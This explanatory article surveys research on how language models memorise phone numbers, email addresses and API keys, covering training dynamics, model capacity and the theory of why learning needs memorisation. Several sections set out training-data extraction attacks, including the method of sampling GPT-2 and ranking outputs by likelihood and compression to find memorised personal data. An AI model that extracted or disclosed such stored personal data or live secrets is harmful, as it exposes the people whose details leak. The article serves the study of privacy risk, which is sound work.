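# Memorisation of personal data and secrets by language models, as a capability and as a safety concern

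## What it means for a model to memorise a phone number or a key

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. It learns to do this from very large collections of text, some of which it can reproduce word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. Much of it is harmless, as when a model reproduces a software licence or the digits of pi. But text gathered from the web also contains people's phone numbers and home addresses, as well as passwords and access keys that somebody left in a public file.

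In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (December 2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave a short fragment of text to GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-2 continued it with a man's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all of them accurate. The researchers had not been looking for this man in particular. They blacked out the details and got his permission before publishing the example. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that an internet search found his details on only six web pages.

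### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) uses a nursery rhyme as an example. After "Mary had a little", a model will give "lamb" a high probability, but if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might predict "wombat" instead.

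A neural network computes the probabilities. It consists of layers of simple computations joined by connections, and the strengths of those connections are numbers called weights. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights. Unless its makers attach a search tool, a model can't look up its training text when it runs, so any text it reproduces comes from the weights and the prompt.

Training sets the weights. A training program takes a passage, looks at the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, and adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The quantity it pushes down is the loss, which for a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ is

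loss = −log [ Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

If each digit of an invented seven-digit phone number is one token, a model with no information gives each digit a probability of one in ten. The whole number then has a probability of one in ten million, and the loss is about 16. If the model instead gives each correct digit a probability of 99%, the whole number has a probability of 93% and the loss falls to 0.07. The formula treats learning how English works and storing this number the same way. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set.

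Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on a very large, general collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen set to fit the model to a task or make it behave like a chat assistant. Fine-tuning may gradually erase some of what the model stored during pretraining, but it can also introduce new private text, such as a company's customer messages.

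A separate procedure generates text by picking one token from the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the top few dozen. If the model ranks the first digit of a stored phone number second, greedy decoding will never produce the number from that prompt, but sampling sometimes will.

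### Verbatim memorisation

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce an exact string because that string was in its training data. The definition needs its "because", since a model can also arrive at a correct string by guessing. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted two models of similar size with passages from a text collection called the Pile. GPT-Neo, whose developers had trained it on the Pile, completed 40% of the passages exactly. GPT-2 had learned from a different collection and still completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. (The researchers deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times, so 40% is no estimate for training text in general.)

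Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a memorised string is in the model, not put there by the prompt. On their account, memorisation happens during training and is a capability latent in the model whatever any user intends. The dispute over this question became public after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article, if one measures it in exactly the right units and translates the result. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorisation from two things that happen later: regurgitation, the output of a memorised string whether or not anyone tried to obtain it, and extraction, a deliberate attempt to obtain one.

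Cooper and Grimmelmann have the stronger argument, but the toothpick joke points to a real problem in designing tests, which is that a prompt can contain the answer. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their own definition has this problem. A model told to repeat a sentence will usually repeat it, so under the definition it "knows" every sentence. They avoided this by using only short prefixes. The instructions for reading an article off a toothpick would have to be about as long and specific as the article, whereas a few words of web text can bring out a stranger's fax number without containing it.

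A model can memorise a phone number or a key without storing it in the weights as a searchable string of characters. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, state that models do not contain bit-for-bit copies of their training data. They measure whether someone can induce a model to generate text from that data.

### With and without the preceding text

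Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a string discoverably memorised if the model produces it when prompted with the exact text that preceded it in training. For example, if a training page reads "For repairs call the caretaker on 555-0142", an auditor with a copy of the page can type everything up to the number and see whether the model produces the number. The researchers call a string extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that produces it.

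The word "extractable" has been used for more than one test. Carlini and colleagues used it in 2022 for the auditor's test. They called a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces *s* under greedy decoding when given some *k*-token prefix that directly precedes *s* in the training data. To interpret a percentage of "extractable" text, a reader needs to know which test produced it.

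The two tests once gave wildly different answers. Auditors with the training text in hand found that many models could complete roughly 1% of it from about 50 tokens of context, whereas the outsiders' attack on GPT-2 had confirmed some 600 sequences out of 40 gigabytes. Nasr and colleagues asked why. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training data, using prompts that did not depend on that data, and let a computer match the output against it. Each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct memorised sequences. So the earlier attack had mostly been working already, and what its designers lacked was a way to recognise training text when they saw it. (The same team later extracted training data from ChatGPT.)

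The preceding text strongly affects whether a model reproduces a memorised string. In the 2022 experiments, a model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continues "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but it continues "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Failing to extract a string is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored it.

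When a model samples its output, one failed attempt to extract a string is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. If a string has a 1% chance of appearing on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after a hundred tries and 95% after three hundred. Hayes and colleagues use this reasoning in their measure, which counts the attempts an adversary needs to obtain the string with a chosen probability.

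Phone numbers are also too short to pass some tests of memorisation on their own. Nasr and colleagues count a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens agree with the training text, to exclude coincidence. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, so a phone number can pass only as part of a longer copied passage. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, test for the string itself. They prompt with the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number and count a hit if that address or number appears anywhere in the continuation. They also define associative memorisation, where the prompt gives only something about the owner, such as a name, which is closer to what a stalker would type. Such a prompt can contain cues, meaning text from which a model could guess the target without having memorised it. For example, an email address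 can often be guessed from its owner's name.

### Personal data, secrets, dummy strings and corporate data

Four kinds of string come up throughout the research. The harm a model can do by reproducing a string depends on its kind, and ranges from none to serious.

| Kind | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information about an identifiable living person | A tenant's private mobile number, which only friends and the landlord have |
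| Secret | A string whose value depends on others not knowing it | The password "heron-lattice-49" to a clinic's appointment system |
| Dummy string | A value with the format of personal data or a secret that belongs to nobody and opens nothing | The number 555-0142 in a sample form |
| Corporate data | Contact details or identifiers of an organisation, usually published on purpose | The switchboard number on a pump manufacturer's website |

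The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, defines personal data broadly in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A string that meets this definition is personal data even if it is easy to find.

An email address can be personal data even if it contains a company's name. The European Commission lists a name.surname address at a company as personal data, but a general "info" address at the same company as not personal. The man's details in the GPT-2 case fall near this border because they were work details but still identified him.

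Secrets in this field are often API keys, which are strings that a program sends to an online service to show whose account it is using. Anyone who has a live key, meaning one the service still accepts, can act as the account's owner until the service cancels the key.

Forms, manuals and films use dummy strings as examples. *555 line numbers*, from NANPA, the administrator of North American phone numbering, reserves 555-0100 to 555-0199 as fictitious, non-working numbers. That range is unusual because people can recognise it on sight. Most strings can't be classified from their characters alone. A ten-digit number could belong to a private home, a company's front desk or nobody.

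### The GPT-2 extraction study

The man's details came from the first large demonstration that an outsider could extract such strings from a general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues took the position of someone who can send text to a model and see the probabilities it assigns, but cannot inspect its weights. They chose GPT-2 because both the model and the web pages it was trained on were public.

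A language model can memorise particular passages even when its average loss is only slightly lower on training text than on new text. The attack on GPT-2 searched for such passages. Many researchers at the time expected it to find little, because they associated memorisation with overfitting, where loss is much lower on training text than on new text, and GPT-2's was only about 10% lower.

The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2, a third from an empty prompt, a third with extra randomness in the opening tokens and a third from a prompt of five to ten tokens of miscellaneous web text. They then ranked the samples by six measures meant to flag memorised text. The simplest, the probability GPT-2 assigned to the sample, mostly turned up licences and repetitive text. It worked better to compare that probability with a second measure, such as how well an ordinary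 file-compression program could compress the sample. If GPT-2 assigns a passage high probability but the passage compresses poorly, it is probably neither repetitive nor a guess. The team took 100 samples from each of the 18 combinations of sampling method and measure and searched the web for them by hand, and OpenAI checked them against the training data.

Of these 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorised text. For the best combination, the share was 67%. This means that at least 604 of the 600,000 samples, or 0.1%, contained memorised text. The true number may be higher, because nobody inspected the other samples. The one-third share among candidates doesn't measure how often GPT-2 regurgitates training text, because the team picked them for looking suspicious.

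Many of the memorised samples were news, log files and licences. Outside the news, 46 samples contained names of individuals and 32 contained contact details. Wallace and colleagues report that names and contact details of people and companies together account for about 13% of the memorised samples. That figure can mislead as a privacy statistic because it includes businesses. Of the 32 samples with contact details, 16 had those of businesses and 16 had those of private individuals, so private contact details appear in under 3% of the memorised samples.

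The study is also relevant to keys, because another 35 samples contained random-looking content such as long identifiers, which resemble access keys whether or not they work as keys. One string of 87 random characters came from a single document, where it appeared ten times. Repetition and larger model size both made memorisation more likely. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and its percentages should not be assumed to apply to current models. But the study did establish that a model can store a rare string exactly without overfitting in the usual sense.

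### Ability or defect, accident or malice, harmful or harmless

Recall can be an ability or a defect, depending on what the model recalls. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) compares two prompts. A model should answer "Providence" when asked for the capital of Rhode Island, but it should not supply a private person's phone number when given his name and the opening words of a sentence about the number. The two answers may both rest on recall. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes memorisation as "deeply intertwined" with learning and generalisation, which would make it hard to remove only the unwanted memorisation.

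Regurgitation differs from malicious disclosure, in which a person or a model releases information in order to harm someone or to gain from the release. Nothing in the GPT-2 study suggests that the model had any aim concerning the man whose number it printed, and the researchers who extracted the number then redacted it. Regurgitation can also happen without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training example among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The measures that could prevent an accidental leak differ from those that could prevent a deliberate one.

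Whether releasing a memorised string hurts anyone also depends on what the string is and where it appears. The man had put his details online as the contact for a software project, so they were not secret. But Carlini and colleagues count the output as a privacy violation under the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that it can be wrong to reveal information outside the setting it was shared for. One example would be a customer-service chatbot giving his phone number to a stranger. If the chatbot gave out a pump manufacturer's switchboard number instead, the company would have little reason to object.

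## How phone numbers and keys enter a model's weights

A model can memorise a string only if its training text contains it, and the public web contains many live keys. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords*, Leon (2025) reports that the company found 11,908 live keys and passwords in 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages.

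The scanner tried each candidate on its service and kept only those the service accepted. The total therefore excludes dummy strings and cancelled keys. Leon notes that unverified strings resembling secrets are far more numerous. Developers had written many of the live keys into the code of public web pages, where any visitor could read them. About 2.76 million pages, or roughly one in a thousand, contained at least one live key.

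Truffle Security found that 63% of the live secrets appeared on more than one page. One key for the WalkScore service appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Secrets repeat partly because some software firms use the same key on many clients' websites.

The full title of Leon's article places the keys in the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which overstates the evidence. Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's training set and scanned only a public archive that DeepSeek also uses. Developers often filter such archives and remove duplicate pages before training. Truffle Security also helped the affected services cancel several thousand of the keys, so those keys no longer work, even if a model memorised them.

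In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-Neo, contains about 12.6 million email addresses but only some 307,000 US and Canadian phone numbers. Their detector flagged over 1.4 million strings as phone numbers, but a manual check of a sample suggested that most were something else. One false positive was the largest integer that many programs can store, which begins with a Dallas area code.

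Filters can also miss phone numbers while catching keys and email addresses. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, compared the source code in two releases of Dolma, an open training collection. The newer release had 65% fewer code snippets containing keys and 91% fewer containing email addresses. But the count of likely phone numbers rose by 69%, although the amount of code grew by only about 4%. The developers of the newer code collection describe filters for email addresses and keys but mention none for phone numbers.

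None of these counts shows that a model stored anything. When Rabin and colleagues prompted two models with code that surrounded sensitive strings in the models' training data, at most 0.63% of the prompts produced a sensitive string on the first try.

### From a guess to an exact copy

Training changes the weights in small steps. For each batch of passages, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

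new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Suppose a training batch contains the invented key "q7Tz4m". The training step on that batch makes "7" more probable after "q", "T" more probable after "q7", and so on for every position at once. A single step usually changes these probabilities only slightly. If the key appears in a later batch, the step on that batch raises them further.

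Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, followed this process with random strings, which a model can predict reliably only by storing them. They trained models on strings of up to 1,024 random letters, showing each string 100 times. At first a model learned only which letters the string used. If the string used all 26, the model was then no more accurate than random guessing, at about one in 26. Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion weights, reached this plateau after about eight passes. It then began to learn which letter belonged at which position, and its accuracy rose towards 100%.

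The models learned the letters in no particular order. A partly stored phone number might therefore have its second, fifth and ninth digits right and the rest wrong. Greedy decoding returns the full string once the correct character is the most probable one at every position, which can happen well before its probability nears 100%. If a model gives each correct character of a 40-character key a probability of 90%, greedy decoding will return the whole key every time, while sampling from the full probability distribution will return it only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015).

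More repetition also shortened the prompt that a model needed. After 30 passes over a 26-letter string, Pythia-1B could predict nearly every next letter from a preceding stretch less than a tenth as long as the string, although it still needed some text before that stretch with the same mix of letters. This puts a widely copied key at greater risk, because an outsider is more likely to have a few characters of context than a whole page.

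Speicher and colleagues also found that once the guessing stage was over, models stored strings from large alphabets in fewer passes than strings from small ones. They note that the keys that are hardest to guess may therefore be the easiest to memorise. But this pattern holds only among random strings. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared ordinary passages with the same passages with their tokens shuffled, and the models memorised more of the ordinary version in nearly every comparison. A model can already partly predict an ordinary sentence, so it has less to store.

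In real training, a lot of other text comes between two appearances of a key, and each batch of it also changes the weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) separates these influences by simulating a further update at saved stages of training and calculating how much of the change in a passage's loss comes from the passage itself and how much from everything else.

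For memorised passages that occurred more than five times, training on other text tended to shift the weights away from reproducing the passage, so the model needed repeated copies to counteract this. Other text had almost no such effect on memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, which would explain how some rare strings stay memorised. The evidence is thin for keys in particular, because the study covered 32 passages of each kind per model and filtered out code.

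### Which strings a model stores

Subramani and colleagues ran the most direct test on phone numbers and email addresses. They took 483 strings that their detector had flagged in the Pile and that they had confirmed by hand. They then prompted Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each string. Under greedy decoding, the largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9b, reproduced 13.6% of the strings exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%.

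The average hides large differences between types. The percentages that Subramani and colleagues published correspond to these counts of exact reproductions:

| Type of string | Number tested | 160 million weights | 1 billion weights | 6.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 5 | 27 | 42 |
| IP address (identifies a device on the internet) | 127 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Phone number without country code | 61 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
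| Phone number with country code | 81 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The largest model reproduced 6 of 142 phone numbers, or about 4%. A model with 410 million weights reproduced five, and one with 2.8 billion reproduced only two. These counts are too small to show much about what makes a model store a phone number. The study also gives no separate figures for private individuals and businesses.

Some of the hits may not be recall, because the preceding text can contain cues, a problem Luo and colleagues set out to control for. Of the 61 phone numbers without a country code, the largest model got the area code right for 12 but the whole number for only two. This hints that cues played a part, since an address earlier on the page could suggest the area code but not the other seven digits.

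Larger models store more overall. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models of between 125 million and 6 billion weights. The share of test passages that a model completed exactly rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The share can't keep rising at this rate indefinitely, because it can't pass 100%. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, from November 2026, still cites the pattern for pretrained models, but describes the literature on comparable laws for fine-tuned models as relatively poor.

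In the same 2022 experiments, models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times and often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. This doesn't prove that repetition was the cause, because text that many websites copy is often simple boilerplate, which a model might learn easily anyway.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested how repetition affects memorisation. They generated artificial biographies with details such as an email address and a long random identifier, which resembles a key. They randomly chose how many copies of each biography to put into the training text, from none to 256. In the easiest tests, which gave the model most of the rest of the biography, a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the model was given only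 the person's name.

When Wei and colleagues put the same copies into 500 billion tokens of text instead of 100 billion, the model memorised less on nearly every test. Memorisation therefore depends on how common a string is relative to the rest of the text, as well as on the number of copies. A model is far more likely to memorise a key that appears 57,029 times in a web archive than one that appears on a single page. Removing duplicates before training helps, but a filter that looks for identical pages could miss a key that appears on many different pages.

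How much a model memorises also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained smaller models, with a billion weights, and confined the copies to one part of training. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model hadn't memorised them, although earlier versions had. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. A developer who trains on sensitive text last, as often happens in fine-tuning, may therefore be using it when the model is most likely to memorise it.

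The timing of the copies during training seems to matter more than the total length of training. Subramani and colleagues state in their summary that more pretraining is associated with more memorisation, but their scores for Pythia-6.9b stay flat from 70,000 training steps to the end at 143,000. Eichin and colleagues found that much of the memorisation happens early. After 10,000 steps, Pythia-1B could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in passages that it would reproduce at the end of training.

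Subramani and colleagues also shortened the prompts from 80 tokens to 40, 20 and then 10, and the output resembled the true strings less each time. With 10 tokens, Pythia-6.9b still scored 0.34 on average, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. However, any overlapping characters raise the score, so a wrong email address scores above 0 if it shares the true address's ".com" ending.

### Strings that appear only once

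Most people's phone numbers don't appear on thousands of pages, so it matters whether a model can memorise text that appears only once in its training data. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that it sometimes can. They looked for passages that appeared once in the training data of Pythia-1B or Amber-7B and that a compression program could barely shrink, which rules out simple repetitive text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real next 64 tokens.

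When a passage did not appear again in training, the model's scores on it rose and fell but did not get worse on average, although models are usually expected to forget such passages gradually. For some passages, Pythia-1B's output was more than 50 edits away from the original after 10,000 training steps but fewer than 10 away at some point in the next 10,000. As far as the researchers could tell, the training data contained no further copy of these passages in between. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories and suggest that later training had only hidden them.

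The test added a small random number to every weight of the model in which the passages seemed lost, repeating this 200 times for each passage and keeping the best result. The noise brought back many of the hidden passages, but it failed for passages that the model had never memorised or hadn't yet been trained on. Drawing 200 samples from the unaltered model didn't bring the hidden passages back. However, that model did assign them a noticeably lower loss than other passages, so an auditor who has the original text can find them without adding noise.

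The main weakness of the study is its definition of "once". The researchers counted another passage as a repeat only if it shared a stretch of at least 30 tokens, so they would miss a slightly reworded copy. Their examples include a chat program's stock reply in Spanish and a website's disclaimer about product claims, both kinds of text that circulate in many versions.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that memorisation from a single appearance in the training data is probably an illusion. They sorted rare passages that Pythia-6.9b could reproduce into four groups. About half the passages followed a template, with the variable parts usually supplied by the prompt. The rest were close variants of more common text, sequences with an obvious pattern, or combinations of frequent phrases.

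They also tried to produce memorisation from a single exposure by inserting a new passage once into the data for a partly trained Pythia-6.9b and continuing training. Recall peaked between 25 and 100 steps later, when the model could reproduce about 12 consecutive tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. They used batches of 128 passages, compared with 1,024 in Pythia's original training, and larger batches weakened the effect for ordinary passages.

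The experiment by Huang and colleagues is the better guide to a typical string, because they knew exactly what the model had seen. Given their results, a model of this size is unlikely to store a 40-character key from one appearance. This is less certain for phone numbers, which take up only a handful of tokens, and for today's much larger models, which need fewer copies. The noise experiment is still useful because it shows that a string can remain in a model's weights after it disappears from the output.

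### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the total amount that a model can store. Their unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss, and they estimate that models built like GPT-2 hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. (A parameter is a single adjustable number in the model, here much the same as a weight.)

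To get that figure, they first had to separate memorisation from generalisation, meaning the general patterns a model learns from its data. If a model correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰, it may have stored the answer or worked it out. Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that represents what anyone could predict from general patterns. A string x that a model expects with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to write down with that model's help. The memorised part is the saving that the trained model brings over the reference:

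bits memorised = −log₂ p_reference(x) − ( −log₂ max[ p_trained(x), p_reference(x) ] )

A reference model that gives every digit a one-in-ten chance needs 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33 bits, to encode an invented phone number of ten random digits. If the trained model gives the whole number a probability of 93%, it needs only 0.1 bits, so it has memorised about 33 bits. But if the page names a city and the reference model can infer the three-digit area code from it, only the other seven digits count, and the memorised part falls to about 23 bits.

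To find the limit, the researchers trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added more sequences, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off at a limit proportional to its number of parameters. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

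With real text, by contrast, once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new ones. Models trained on the largest datasets, with duplicates carefully removed, completed passages from training no more often than passages they had never seen. This result covers average text that occurs once, so it doesn't show that a key on thousands of pages is safe from memorisation.

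At 3.6 bits per parameter, a single secret takes up very little room:

| String | Information | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number of ten random digits | 10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33 bits | about 9 |
| Key of 40 characters drawn from 64 symbols | 40 × log₂ 64 = 240 bits | about 67 |

By the same arithmetic, all of the roughly 307,000 phone numbers in the Pile would fit into about 2.8 million parameters, or 0.04% of Pythia-6.9b. Yet that model reproduced only 6 of the 142 it was tested on. A model fails to store most phone numbers because training doesn't repeat them enough or because other text overwrites them, not because it lacks room.

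The sum also leaves out the cost of finding the number again. A stored phone number is useless to anyone unless some prompt leads to it, so the model must also store a link between the number and a name or a piece of surrounding text. Nor do nine particular parameters hold the number. Huang and colleagues found that what triggers a memorised passage is spread across many parts of the model's internal state, and that ordinary language prediction fills in some of the tokens. (Real phone numbers, on the other hand, hold slightly less than 33 bits, because some combinations of digits are not valid.)

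The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the conditions. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 2 bits per parameter when a model meets each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it meets each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from an experiment with random labels. At 0.8 bits, the 40-character key would need 300 parameters instead of 67, which is still a tiny share of a model with billions of parameters.

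## Why accurate learning can require storing single examples

A model has ample room for rare strings, but that doesn't explain why training would lead it to store them. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that even a better training method often couldn't keep the general patterns and drop the one-off details without losing accuracy.

Feldman studied classifiers, programs that assign each input a label, such as "bird" for a photo. Neural networks often classify 95% to 100% of their training examples correctly but only 50% to 80% of new ones. A network with such a gap must have memorised many individual labels, including some that people entered by mistake. The most accurate classifiers memorised labels in this way, although the standard theory treated memorisation as something to prevent.

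### Examples that are the only one of their kind

Feldman's argument starts with long-tailed data distributions, in which rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the whole. In photos of birds, for example, a few combinations of species and angle are common and a great many are rare. A training set of *n* examples drawn from such a distribution will contain some kinds exactly once. These examples are called singletons.

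Suppose a training set of *n* photos contains one photo of a shoebill, a grey bird with an enormous beak, and nothing else in the set would lead a classifier to label it "bird". If shoebills make up about one in *n* of all photos, storing the label will help classify new photos. If they are a thousand times rarer, storing it will barely help. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner can keep the useful single examples only by keeping the useless ones too. In a long-tailed distribution, kinds with a frequency near 1/*n* are together common enough that ignoring them all would noticeably reduce accuracy.

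The same reasoning applies to a mislabelled singleton, because the learner has no similar examples from which to detect the mistake. But if the mislabelled photo shows a pigeon, the learner has hundreds of correctly labelled pigeon photos, and memorising the mistake can reduce accuracy.

Feldman defines memorisation of a label by removing the example. For a training method A, a training set S and its *i*-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

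mem(A, S, i) = Pr[a model trained on S gives yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on S without example *i* gives yᵢ for xᵢ]

These are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. If models trained with the shoebill photo label it correctly 95% of the time and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, the score is 0.65. An ordinary pigeon photo scores close to 0. This differs from verbatim memorisation, because a classifier with a score of 0.65 on the shoebill photo might be unable to reproduce any of the picture.

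Feldman then proved a lower bound on the cost of leaving singletons out. In its simplest form:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the frequency that one should expect a kind to have, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. If α stands for a kind's unknown frequency, then

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

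This is an average of the possible frequencies, each weighted by the chance that a kind with that frequency would appear exactly once in *n* draws.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and each one that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/*n* to the error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%. (The product of 0.17 and 0.47 is 0.08, and blind guessing would still get a tenth of the labels right.)

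The bound holds for every learning method, but its size depends on the data. If no kinds have a frequency near 1/*n*, τ₁ is negligible and ignoring singletons barely increases the error. The argument for memorisation also requires that the learner can't work out a singleton's label from the other examples.

### Removing memorised photos

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and 4,000 on subsets of a smaller collection, CIFAR-100. For each photo, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. This avoided retraining a network without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

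About 32% of the ImageNet training photos had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new photos by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of photos at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised photos therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than average.

The theory also predicts that classifying particular new photos correctly will depend on particular memorised ones. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photo raised the chance of a correct answer on a test photo by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test photos, and 774 of the 888 depended this strongly on only one training photo. When they retrained without the training photos in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test photos fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the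 888 photos accounted for nearly all of that loss.

Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the collections, because the strongest influences were almost always between near-duplicates or photos from the same set. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, however. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in machine learning, notes that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example, and that a mislabelled example can look the same during training as a useful rare one.

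Photos are also quite different from text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first work to test the theory on language tasks, and a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describes its results as further support.

### When a learner must keep irrelevant details

A label is a small part of an example, and a phone number on a web page is usually not a label. Brown, Bun, Feldman and two colleagues therefore asked when an accurate learner must retain whole examples. Their paper, *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), describes two tasks that require this.

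The first is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each of *n* sources has its own hidden string of *d* random bits. A training example gives the source's identifier, a prefix of its string of random length, and the next bit as the label. Noise may flip some of the bits. At test time, the learner receives an identifier and a new prefix and must predict the next bit. With *n* training examples, about 37% are the only example from their source.

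Each test asks for a single bit, but the learner doesn't know in advance which one, so it has to store the whole stretch. For one source without noise, Brown and colleagues proved that

I(X; M) ≥ (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

I(X; M) is the number of bits of information the model M contains about the training example X. The first factor, (d + 1)/2, is the average length of the stretch with its label. The letter ε stands for the learner's error rate minus that of the best possible learner, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If *d* is 999, the average example has 500 bits. A learner with the lowest possible error rate must retain all 500, and one that errs one percentage point more often must still retain about 429.

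For the full task with noise, a near-optimal model must hold an amount of information at least proportional to *n* × *d*, which is a constant fraction of the entire training set. This amount excludes everything that an observer who knew the hidden strings could already predict, so it is mostly the noise in particular examples, which is useless for predicting anything else. As its error approaches the minimum, the model must contain nearly all of this information about the singletons.

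In the second task, each group of strings shares fixed values at a few positions, and all other positions are random. One string doesn't show which positions are fixed, so a learner given only one string from a group must keep information about most positions. Customers' messages to a shop could pose a similar problem. If one message contains an unusual greeting, an order number and a phone number, that message alone doesn't show which of these will help a learner recognise the same customer's next message.

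Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data for the second task. They recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average, using only the models' outputs. The proofs show that the information is in the model, but not that anyone could extract it efficiently.

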